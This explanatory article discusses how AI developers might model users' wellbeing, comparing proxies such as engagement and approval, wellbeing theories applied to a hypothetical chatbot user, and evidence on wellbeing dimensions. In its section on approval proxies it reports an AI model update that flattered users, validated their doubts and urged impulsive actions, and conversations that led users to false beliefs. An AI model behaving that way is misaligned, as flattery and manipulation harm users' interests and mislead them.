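# Modelling human wellbeing for AI systems: choosing dimensions and interpreting changes

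## What it means to model wellbeing for an AI system

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Theories differ on what it consists of, but researchers who measure it usually break it into dimensions, such as life satisfaction or loneliness, that they can describe and measure separately. Modelling wellbeing for an AI system means working out which dimensions matter for that system, in the setting where people use it, and how the system's features affect those dimensions. A feature is any property of the system that its makers can change, such as a chat assistant's tone, voice or memory of earlier conversations.

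The two hard parts of modelling wellbeing are choosing among many possible dimensions and deciding whether a particular software feature caused a score to rise or fall. Attributing a change to a feature is easy to get wrong because people's lives also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to software.

The wellbeing being modelled is people's, not the AI's. Most of these people are users, but an assistant also affects people who never use it. If someone asks a chatbot to judge a quarrel with their partner, the answer may affect the partner, whom a survey of users would miss. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, and who receives the benefits and harms.

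### Why engagement and approval fall short

Companies already steer their AI systems, usually by a proxy, which is an easily collected signal that stands in for what they care about. Early recommender systems, which pick the next video or post, were designed to maximize clicks, views and likes. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms later noticed these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests and moved to measures such as retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Retention is still a proxy, since people also keep coming back to things they are addicted to.

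Developers rely heavily on human approval to train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grant that this works when a person can judge success immediately, as with working code. They worry about advice on relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that would help.

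OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The update combined the ratings signal with other changes. Each had looked beneficial in isolation, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem. The episode illustrates the risk of training a model on user approval, and the difficulty of tracing a change in its behaviour to a cause even when developers know exactly what they changed.

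Broader evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to do this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average where the transcript showed that users had already acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with regret. It stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed.

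This evidence has limits. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Each type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in the study's main sample. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting answers by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. Approval is probably a decent guide for most requests, but a bad one for the minority of personal conversations where wellbeing is most obviously at stake.

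Some developers have moved away from the crudest proxies. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and describes work on measuring long-term usefulness. But it also treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness and, as with retention on a video platform, people may keep returning without being better off.

Others want to aim at wellbeing directly. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider optimise and evaluate at least one opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that human flourishing, a broad state in which most aspects of a life are good, should become a technical target alongside safety. Its authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

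A company that optimises for users' wellbeing can be accused of paternalism, because it has to hold some view of what is good for them. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn against systems that push people towards a limited set of values and call it benevolence. In practice, follow-up surveys are also noisy, and tracking people's lives over months invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the wellbeing mode themselves, see the reasons when the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it. This only partly solves the problem, because users who switch on the mode still get its makers' definition of wellbeing. The choice of dimensions therefore matters just as much in an opt-in product.

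### Why the logs do not contain the answer

A company could try to estimate users' wellbeing from their stored conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) shows what this can measure. From about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic used an automated tool to pick out 131,484 that people had for emotional or psychological reasons. It scored the sentiment of users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared each user's first three messages with the last three. In coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations, users' messages were slightly more positive at the end than at the beginning.

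Anthropic declined to conclude that the conversations made people feel better, because the analysis covers only the language people used within single conversations, not their psychological states or overall wellbeing. Another possible explanation is that people tend to open by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral words, which alone would raise the measured sentiment.

More detailed logs would help only a little in modelling wellbeing. Two people might each chat with an assistant until two in the morning, one because she is lonely and the other because she is enjoying a project. Their hours of use, and perhaps much of the text, could look alike. Wellbeing depends partly on conscious experience, so researchers generally have to ask people about it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, point out that platforms collect behavioural data by default,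 while research on how behaviour relates to self-reported wellbeing is limited and inconclusive. They also concede that platforms cannot keep sending users questionnaires, so a company will usually have far more behavioural data than self-reports.

### A feedback loop with seven challenges

The same paper, by four design researchers at Delft University of Technology and Imperial College London, gives the most direct account of what modelling wellbeing for an AI system involves. It draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. A company that wanted to steer an AI system by wellbeing would need a similar loop, in which it modelled wellbeing in the system's setting, assessed it, designed changes to improve it, optimised the system towards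 that goal, and then repeated the cycle. Van der Maden and colleagues identify seven challenges within this loop.

| Stage | Challenge | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Choosing the dimensions | There are many theories of wellbeing, and the suitable one varies with the setting |
| Modelling | Interpreting fluctuations | Wellbeing has many causes, most of them outside the system |
| Assessing | Measuring wellbeing in context | Standard questionnaires aim for stability, while the technology and its uses change quickly |
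| Assessing | Turning experiences into metrics | No agreed method connects interviews with a few people to numbers for a whole platform |
| Designing | Finding changes that help | There are few worked examples, and it is unclear which part of the system to alter |
| Optimising | Handling trade-offs | A gain in social connection, say, may cost some autonomy |
| Optimising | Matching the pace | Wellbeing changes slowly and software changes fast |

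The list draws on the authors' experience and their reading of the literature. It is a way of organising the problem, and the choice of seven items isn't based on an experiment. Its most useful point may be that the loop involves a whole organisation and not only an algorithm. At Netflix, for instance, a change could mean recommending something different, switching off autoplay, or giving the board something besides growth and engagement to consider when it decides what to buy.

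Modelling comes before measurement, design and optimisation, so a mistake in the model affects all three. If a team picks the wrong dimension, it will design for and optimise the wrong thing, even if it measures that dimension carefully.

### Choosing dimensions without an agreed procedure

For Netflix, modelling starts with choosing which dimensions of wellbeing matter for viewers. Enjoyment and sleep are obvious candidates, and time with other people may be another. Van der Maden and colleagues use the example of watching "just one more episode", which is pleasant at midnight but regrettable the next morning. A team would score the extra episode as a success if it measured only enjoyment, but as a failure if it measured tiredness or regret.

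Research on wellbeing does not settle which dimensions an AI system should model. Hedonic approaches concern pleasant and unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, while eudaimonic approaches concern living and functioning well, including purpose, growth and good relationships. Designers could also draw on work about quality of life, or on non-Western ideas such as ubuntu and ikigai. The system's purpose narrows the choice somewhat, since physical health may be central for a diet app and social connection for a social network. But van der Maden and colleagues report that there is no agreed process for deciding which dimensions to prioritise for a given system.

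They also say that any such process would have to balance specificity against how widely the results apply. Designers learn more about what to change from a measure built for one setting. A measure of stress at work, for example, can point to workplace relations in a way that a question about life as a whole cannot. But specific results carry over less well to other places and times, so a company that invents its own dimensions may learn a lot about its product and be unable to compare it with anything else.

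Two 2026 papers on conversational AI still divide wellbeing differently. Denton and colleagues use four headings: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency. Anderson and colleagues look at outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. The lists overlap and both are reasonable, but two developers could judge the same assistant differently if each followed a different list.

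### Tying a change to a feature

Once a team has chosen its dimensions of wellbeing, it needs a contextual model, which describes how those dimensions appear in the system's setting and how the system's features affect them. The model has to explain fluctuations, meaning any rise or fall in a wellbeing score over time, whatever the cause.

Causation can run both ways. Good sleep improves mental health, and vice versa. People who use a lot of social media may feel worse because of it, or turn to it because they already feel bad. Effects may also depend on the time span. An evening of Netflix may do someone good that night, while the habit may have a different effect over a year.

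Any platform is also only a small part of a user's life, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in wellbeing. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager on Instagram whose eating habits change. The cause might be a feed that showed only one type of body, a breakup, or a new fitness programme. Instagram can see the feed but does not reliably know about the breakup, and even if it did, it would have to work out which of many outside events mattered. They conclude that establishing a cause requires measuring wellbeing in a way that accounts for the complexity of people's lives. Taken literally, this would require a company to collect a great deal of private information about its users, which is what privacy advocates fear.

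Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potentially disempowering ones became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The same reasoning about causes applies to disempowerment as to low wellbeing, though the two are different. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models were an obvious possible cause.

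The researchers then considered other explanations. Users had shifted towards riskier topics, such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift could not explain all of the increase. More conversations also showed signs that the user was vulnerable. Users may have been worse off or more willing to say so, or different people may have been leaving ratings. For example, as models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. The rate also rose gradually over several months, whereas a model release alone should have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the rise to any single cause. Another half a million records of the same kind would probably not have helped them identify one, because they lacked information about who the users were and what else had changed.

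### A worked case: the warmer assistant

In a hypothetical example, the makers of a general chat assistant give it a warmer tone for all users on the same day. They survey users every month with an instrument, a fixed set of questions with scoring rules. Some instruments are longer, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people rate five statements from 1 to 7. This one has a single question, "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" The mean answer was 7.2 in the last survey before the change and 7.0 in the next one.

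To judge the size of that fall, the makers need to know how much users' scores differ from one another. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores are spread around their mean, is 2.0 here. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of users would have answered between 5.2 and 9.2 in the first survey.

An effect size expresses a difference in a form that allows comparison across instruments, often as a fraction of the SD:

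(7.0 − 7.2) ÷ 2.0 = −0.1

The mean has fallen by 0.1 SD, which is small. On the same bell-curve assumption, a random respondent from the earlier survey would be more satisfied than one from the later survey about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. But a small shift in the mean can hide larger changes for some users. Everyone might have dropped by 0.2 points, or one user in ten might have dropped by 2 points while the rest stayed the same, and a company should care much more about the second possibility.

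The makers did not run a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets which version. If they had given the warmer tone to a random half of users, the two groups would have differed only by chance and by the version they used. Breakups and fitness programmes would have been about equally common in both groups, and nobody would have needed to record them. A randomised trial would have greatly reduced the Instagram problem, but it would not have helped the makers choose which dimension to measure.

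The two survey means and the standard deviation are compatible with several explanations for the 0.1 SD fall in life satisfaction after the assistant's tone became warmer. The warmer tone may have harmed users, which would be a reason to restore the old one. The fall could also be survey noise, a seasonal effect, or the result of a different mix of users answering the second survey. Or life satisfaction may have been the wrong thing to measure, since a warmer assistant might change loneliness first, and loneliness may have decreased.

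## Theories of wellbeing and what each tells a system to count

Whether life satisfaction was the right measure after the assistant's change of tone depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers have argued about that since Plato, and a single case can show where their answers differ.

Ruth, a hypothetical user, talks every evening to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. She feels better every day than she used to. She is glad she took up the habit and intends to keep it. She also sees her friends less. We assume that the chatbot caused all of this, which leaves only the question of whether her life is going better or worse.

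Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into the three kinds Parfit (1984) described in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or love, are good for people whether or not they want them.

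All three families concern what is good for someone in itself. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, distinguishes this from what causes someone to be better or worse off. Clean water makes people better off and house fires make them worse off, but only through their effects on something else. A company that tracks sleep or screen time is usually tracking such causes, and it still has to decide which intrinsic goods or harms they affect.

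### Hedonism

Hedonists count Ruth's habit as a gain, at least so far. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, and wellbeing is total pleasure minus total pain. The view appeals mainly because it is hard to see how anything could benefit people who get no enjoyment from it. Parfit describes hedonists who ask whether the goods on a rival list, such as knowledge and rational activity, would be worth having without any enjoyment or any wish for them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the value lay in the enjoyment.

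The total runs over a whole life, so a hedonist can't stop at Ruth's current mood. Suppose she gains half a point a day on a 10-point mood scale for two years, and in the third year, with few friends left to call, she loses a full point a day:

(0.5 × 730) − (1 × 365) = 0

Over three years, the habit would have been worth nothing to her, although any survey in the first two years would have shown a benefit.

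Hedonists also have to say what pleasure is, and their answer affects what to ask Ruth. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no feeling in common. He suggests that they are all pleasures because people want them while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in great pain than be happy and confused. On Parfit's version, preference-hedonism, the painful state was better for Freud, but a mood questionnaire would have rated it worse. If Ruth found that she would rather be tired out by her friends than soothed by software, her rising mood scores would mislead even a preference-hedonist.

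The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. A companion chatbot is much less powerful, and Ruth knows what it is. But if some of her comfort comes from a false sense that somebody is thinking about her during the day, hedonists have to count that comfort at full value.

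The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out a hedonist reply to the experience machine objection. People get more pleasure from activities when they value them for their own sake, so hedonism itself can explain why the machine seems so unattractive. According to the entry, philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one example.

Adding up pleasures causes a different problem, because it implies that an oyster feeling very faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a person with eighty rich years. John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of higher quality than others offers a way to avoid this result, but his critics reply that it brings in a value other than pleasure. Some people accept the result about the oyster. For a product team, the risk is that a system that maximises the sum of small comforts may crowd out things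 that are rarer and better.

### Desire theories

The experience machine is one reason to prefer a desire theory, since someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences for a more practical reason. Pleasure is hard to measure, but people reveal their preferences through their choices, which are easy to observe. A company relies on a crude version of this idea when it takes Ruth's nightly return to the chatbot as evidence that the chatbot is good for her.

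Parfit's addiction case shows what is wrong with the crude version. A man wakes every morning with a very strong desire for a drug, which is free and always at hand. Injecting it gives him no pleasure, but going without it would hurt. Suppose his morning desire has a strength of 10 and his standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3. If every desire counts in proportion to its strength, the addiction improves his life by 7 a day (10 minus 3), a conclusion Parfit finds implausible.

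One repair would be to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop, and would also rather not have that desire. Ignoring the desire would imply that the agony was not bad for them. Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global desire is to be free of the drug.

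Ruth enjoys her habit and endorses it, so she gains whether we count her daily desires or her global ones. Heathwood doubts the addiction case itself. He argues that satisfying a strong desire one is aware of would surely be pleasant, and that a harmless pleasure someone craves and always gets is much like morning coffee. This is probably the best argument for leaving Ruth alone, but it depends on the habit doing her no other harm, and she sees her friends less.

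Ruth's endorsement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because she might have endorsed the alternative too. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and never regretting it, though he would never have regretted going to a party either. His lack of regret can't show that he chose the better evening, because the same reasoning would have favoured the party if he had gone. He has to compare how glad he would have been in each case. Ruth would have to compare how she feels about her life now with how she would have felt without the chatbot. She can't report the second, but a randomised trial could estimate the average difference for people like her.

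The chatbot may also have changed what Ruth wants. In one of Heathwood's examples, a billionaire offers people a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them, together with a pill that will make them want all three. Once they took the pill, the new life would satisfy more of their desires. Heathwood would turn the offer down, but he believes the new life would be better for him. By the same reasoning, if evenings with the chatbot have left Ruth with no wish for company, she loses little by not having any.

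One objection to counting satisfied desires is that people may stop wanting what they cannot have. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, recalls Martha Nussbaum's discussion of these adaptive preferences. Nussbaum's examples include women whose society expects them to forgo education and to eat only after everyone else has finished. They may want neither schooling nor enough food, so their desires are satisfied, yet something has clearly gone wrong.

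Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires that people would have if they knew the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life outside. A nineteen-year-old who has confided in a chatbot since age twelve might be in a similar position, but Ruth is not, because she remembers having friends round.

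A desire theory also needs a rule for which desires count toward a person's own wellbeing. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and hoping for a cure. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life has not improved. He therefore considers a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this leaves out a fan's desire for their team to win, which seems to matter to how the fan's life goes.

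Even the narrower version counts much more than what a person feels. In another of Parfit's examples, an exiled father never learns that his children's lives have gone badly because of his mistakes. He wanted above all to be a good parent, so his life has gone worse. Ruth may want to be someone her friends can rely on. If one of them goes through a divorce without thinking of calling her, that is a loss to Ruth even if she never finds out, in which case neither her mood nor her survey answers would show it.

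### Objective lists and hybrids

John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all the options, wants above all to count blades of grass. Anyone who thinks this life is going badly, even though the mathematician is getting exactly what they want, has a reason to accept an objective list. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of dignity. On a desire theory, deception is bad for Ruth because she does not want it. List theorists say instead that the badness of deception explains why people do not want to be deceived.

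*A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Ruth has more pleasure, probably more happiness, and less friendship. Fletcher leaves open how much each good matters relative to the others, so we can't tell from his list whether she is better off overall. But a company that accepted the list would have to measure more than her mood.

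Critics often call such lists elitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. Fletcher answers that every item on his list involves the person's own attitudes: friendship requires affection, for example, and achievement requires an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that autonomy can go on a list, and that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to interfere with them. A company could believe that Ruth's habit is making her life worse in some way and still leave the choice to her without contradicting itself.

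Fletcher also considers the objection that any list is arbitrary. He replies that everyone's explanations stop somewhere, and that hedonists have no deeper account of why pleasure is good. He suggests testing an item by imagining two people who differ only in how much of it they have. If two women have the same pleasures and achievements but one has closer friends, most people would probably say she is better off, which is some evidence that friendship belongs on the list. Ruth's case depends on how much friendship an hour of comfort every evening is worth, which the test does not show.

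Parfit ends his appendix with a composite view, which philosophers now call a hybrid theory. On this view, wellbeing consists of wanting and enjoying things that are worth having. Pleasure in worthless things counts for little or nothing, and so does knowledge or love without pleasure. Whether Ruth gains would then depend on what she enjoys. Her pleasure counts if the chatbot helps her think clearly about her work, but perhaps not if it mainly flatters her. If she had been seeing her friends purely out of duty, she has lost less than it appears.

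### Psychological models

Psychologists mostly leave aside why something is good for people and draw up lists that they can turn into questionnaires. Van der Maden and colleagues cite two reviews that identify Ed Diener's model as the most prominent in the hedonic tradition. It has three parts: satisfaction with life, the presence of positive emotions and the absence of negative ones. Ruth does well on this model because her feelings have improved and, since she endorses how she spends her evenings, she will probably rate her life at least as highly as before. The satisfaction part is not strictly hedonist, because it measures a person's judgement of their life as a whole, which makes it closer to a global desire theory.

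Carol Ryff's model belongs to the eudaimonic tradition and has six dimensions, which Bonacchi, Chiesi and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and sound assessment of well-being within a multi-dimensional approach*, describe roughly as follows:

- self-acceptance: a person's attitude towards themselves and their past
- autonomy: a sense of independence, including from cultural norms
- environmental mastery: the ability to manage one's life and surroundings
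- personal growth: the pursuit of continued development
- purpose in life: having goals and believing that one's life is meaningful
- positive relations: the quality of relationships with others

The full questionnaire has 84 statements, 14 for each dimension, and people rate their agreement with each on a six-point scale. Ruth might now hesitate over the positive relations statement that others would describe her as giving and willing to share her time. Her autonomy score could rise, because one autonomy statement is about having confidence in one's opinions when most people disagree. An agreeable chatbot may well give her that confidence, though it isn't obvious that this would be good for her.

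In Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, people must satisfy three needs to do well: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means acting willingly, in ways one endorses, unlike Ryff's dimension of the same name. Ruth has autonomy in this sense. Competence means feeling effective at what one does, and her story contains no evidence about it. Relatedness means feeling connected to others and cared for. She may well feel cared for by the chatbot, in which case her score depends on whether the questions refer only to people.

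Martin Seligman's PERMA model takes its name from its parts: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing covers how happy and satisfied people are, their health in body and mind, whether their lives have meaning, how good their character is, and how close they are to others. He adds financial and material stability as a sixth domain, which helps people keep the other five. Both models combine feelings with relationships, so both give Ruth a mixed result. If her positive emotion rose by 2 points on PERMA and her relationships fell by 2, the average of the five parts would not move:

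(2 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0

Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had happened to her.

The wording of the questions may matter more than the choice between these models. If a questionnaire asks how content Ruth is with her friendships, she may answer as she did a year ago, because she no longer wants more from them. If it asks how many evenings she spent with friends last month, the number will be lower than it was a year ago.

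### Opportunities and communities

Amartya Sen's capability approach focuses on what people are able to do rather than how they feel. It distinguishes functionings, the things people are or do, from capabilities, their genuine opportunities to be or do them. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* (Östlund, 2024) repeats Sen's contrast between fasting and starving. Both people go without food, but the person fasting could eat, and seems better off for that reason. An opportunity is genuine only if the person's own condition and their circumstances together make it possible.

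Ruth's lack of social contact could be of either kind. If her friends still invite her and she would rather stay in, she has kept the capability. If they have stopped asking, or if she has become too anxious to go, she has lost it, and the loss counts even on evenings when she is happy alone. A company could ask her whether she has someone to call if she wants to go out on Saturday. Capability theorists disagree about which opportunities belong on the list. Nussbaum offers a fixed list, while Sen would leave the choice to public discussion.

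Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index has nine domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, cultural diversity and resilience, good governance, community vitality, ecological diversity and resilience, and living standards. Each indicator has a threshold for what counts as enough, and exceeding it doesn't raise a person's score. Ruth's better mood would fall under psychological wellbeing, and her withdrawal mostly under community vitality. A very sociable woman who became fairly sociable might show no loss, while an equal drop could put someone who started out less sociable below the threshold.

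Ubuntu is a family of southern African ideas often summarized as "a person is a person through other persons." Thinkers in this tradition disagree about the details, but they generally regard relationships as part of living well rather than a replaceable source of good feelings. On most readings, then, Ruth's withdrawal is a loss even though she does not mind it. Her friends also lose her company.

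The table gives the likely result for Ruth on each account, with some guesswork about how she would answer.

| Account | Result for Ruth | What a company would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Gain, unless later loneliness outweighs it | Her feelings over years, not weeks |
| Global desire theory | Gain, if her endorsement is informed and her other wishes for her life come true | What she wants for her life, whether she gets it, and how she would have felt without the chatbot |
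| Objective list | More pleasure, less friendship | Each good separately, including the state of her friendships |
| Hybrid theory | Depends on what she enjoys | Her enjoyment and the worth of what she enjoys |
| Diener | Gain | Life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion |
| Ryff | Probable loss in positive relations, otherwise unclear | Six aspects of how she functions |
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy kept, relatedness uncertain | Whether she acts willingly, feels capable and feels connected to people |
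| PERMA | Mixed | Five parts, reported separately |
| VanderWeele | Mixed | Six domains, including health and character |
| Capability approach | Loss only if she can no longer see friends when she wants to | Her real opportunities |
| Gross National Happiness | Loss only if she falls below a sufficient level | Community life, time use and other conditions, as well as mood |
| Ubuntu | Loss | Her relationships, from both sides |

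Almost every account gives some weight to Ruth's better mood, but they differ mainly over whether her friendships matter apart from how she feels about them. A company that wanted a favourable result could get one by choosing Diener's model, a respectable and widely used measure.

### Can each system have its own standard?

Perhaps no single account is right for every purpose. Alexandrova, in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, complains that philosophers built the three families of theories to apply to any human being in any situation, so nobody can use them to tell whether a particular questionnaire, such as one for people with diabetes, measures wellbeing. She also argues that the word's meaning shifts with context, so that a development economist, a doctor and a close friend use different standards when they judge how someone is doing.

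Alexandrova's main example is Masha, a heavily pregnant woman who falls on the ice. A passer-by asks how she is and is satisfied that she can get home without terrible pain. A close friend hears that she regrets quitting her PhD and worries about her partner's job, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker notes her savings and supportive family, and concludes that she is doing well. Masha's life is the same in all three cases, so Alexandrova infers that context determines both which goods count and how much of each is enough.

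She wants philosophers to develop what she calls mid-level theories, which suit particular kinds of people and purposes. For AI, that could mean one standard for a homework tutor, another for a coding assistant and a third for a companion for recently bereaved people. This seems sensible up to a point, since a homework tutor has little reason to ask children about their purpose in life.

Systems are hard to compare when their developers define wellbeing differently. Suppose one company defines it as relief from low mood, another defines it as having people to rely on, and each company's companion app meets its own standard. A regulator who wants to know which app is better for lonely people has no common scale. Gavran Miloš argues against Alexandrova that if the concept itself differs between contexts, claims about wellbeing can't be compared, and nobody has grounds for criticising a bad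 local standard. The danger is greater when the company that sells the product also describes the context.

In *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, Fletcher (2019) agrees with Alexandrova that whether someone counts as "doing well" depends on context, just as whether someone counts as tall does. A patient can be doing really well for someone who was in a bad accident last week. But he denies that wellbeing itself changes with context. He thinks people in everyday life attend to different aspects of one thing, and that the social worker is checking resources that usually lead to it. On this view, the first app measures mood, the second measures relationships, and neither company can claim to have measured wellbeing as a whole.

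Östlund, who defends contextualism, grants that ranking two arrangements requires a shared standard. On his view, promoting pleasant addictive substances may be good for people by a standard of pleasure, and banning them may be good by a standard of health, without contradiction. He also holds that torture, homelessness, domination and unending addiction are bad for people everywhere, so no local standard may count them as good. Applied to companion chatbots, this limit would rule out any standard that counted a user's addiction as a success, but it would not rank two apps that both avoided these harms.

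Östlund reports that Alexandrova and Polly Mitchell reply to Fletcher that any overarching concept of wellbeing is too thin to use until someone specifies its content. They have a point in practice, because Fletcher's list of six goods has no weights, so a regulator who adopted it still could not rank the two apps. But his view is still a reason to make both companies report on the same aspects of wellbeing, so that neither can drop the question about friends by saying its product is for something else.

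### Why more data would not settle it

Suppose the chatbot's makers knew everything about Ruth: her mood in every minute, every message from her friends, what she would want if she were fully informed, and how her life would have gone without the chatbot. A hedonist and a list theorist could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether she was better off. Their disagreement would be about which facts matter for their own sake, and no further fact about Ruth would resolve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any theory of wellbeing rests on reflective judgement, even one that draws on empirical evidence.

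Psychologists had a version of this dispute in the mid-2000s, as Alexandrova recalls. Some researchers wanted to measure people's experiences, while others preferred to ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The two approaches produced different results even for how painful a colonoscopy was overall. Alexandrova came to think that the two sides were studying different things rather than disagreeing about measurement, and that the open question was how each of those things related to wellbeing.

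Data can still show whether the improvement in mood lasts, whether people regret the habit once they see what they have lost, and whether those who lose touch with friends become unhappy later. If nearly everyone in Ruth's position ended up lonely, regretted the habit and had nobody to call, it would count as a loss under all three families of theory. The theories have different implications when the good feelings last and the user stays glad of the habit, but the friends are still gone.

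A team that uses data to give the most weight to the dimensions that best predict life satisfaction is already treating life satisfaction as the final standard, which is the point in dispute. If friendship turned out to predict it only weakly, someone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction would conclude that friendship matters less than people think, while a list theorist would conclude that life satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people's lives are going.

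## Do the dimensions differ in practice?

The choice between theories of wellbeing would rarely matter in practice if people with close friends nearly always had good moods and high life satisfaction too. A company could then measure any one of these dimensions and learn roughly how its users were doing on the rest. Psychologists have tested whether the dimensions go together by giving people several wellbeing questionnaires and checking how closely the scores agree.

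*Review of 99 self-report measures for assessing well-being in adults* (Linton, Dieppe and Medina-Lara, 2016) found 99 questionnaires even after excluding those for children or for people with particular illnesses. They ranged in length from one question to 317 and together covered 196 dimensions, 136 of which appeared in only one questionnaire.

The reviewers grouped dimensions with similar definitions, for example putting hearing and vision under physical senses. This produced six themes: mental wellbeing; social wellbeing; physical wellbeing; spiritual wellbeing; activities and functioning; and personal circumstances, such as financial security. A seventh group contained measures of overall wellbeing.

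The count of 196 dimensions almost certainly overstates how many different things there are to measure. Linton and colleagues themselves found it unclear how life purpose differs from life meaning, or happiness from emotional wellbeing. They also found that instruments rarely separate the causes of wellbeing from wellbeing itself. But definitions alone can't show which dimensions differ in practice, since two that sound different may still rise and fall together.

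### The case for a single dimension

In 2008 Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King published a paper on the drawbacks of distinguishing hedonic from eudaimonic wellbeing. A year later they described the two as traditions of research, not distinct types of happiness. Kashdan then helped to test the idea in *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017), which compared Diener's model (life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion) with the five parts of PERMA in a survey of 517 US adults. The survey was run through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

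The team used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why people's answers go together. In the confirmatory version, researchers decide in advance which scales belong to which factor. Here one factor stood for whatever Diener's three parts had in common, and the other for whatever the five parts of PERMA had in common. The correlation between the two factors was 0.98, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the scores line up perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common:

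0.98² ≈ 0.96

Both models include positive emotion, which might have inflated the correlation. But it was still 0.95 after the team removed happiness and positive emotions.

Goodman and colleagues also compared how the two factors correlated with 24 character strengths, such as curiosity and gratitude. The correlations differed by only 0.02 on average. When they sorted participants by their pattern of scores, they found three groups, which scored low, medium or high on everything. No group combined good moods with poor relationships, the pattern Ruth might show after a few years with her chatbot.

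Larger studies have found similar results. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier work led by Disabato that found correlations above 0.90 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in each of seven world regions. That work included 7,617 participants from 109 countries, according to The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*.

The largest study they cite, by Longo and others, had 41,461 participants and first produced a correlation of only 0.76 between positive feelings and positive functioning. However, most questions about feelings were worded positively and most about functioning were worded negatively, and people tend to answer the two kinds differently. When the researchers repeated the study with positive wording throughout, the correlation rose to 0.97.

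### What the 0.98 leaves out

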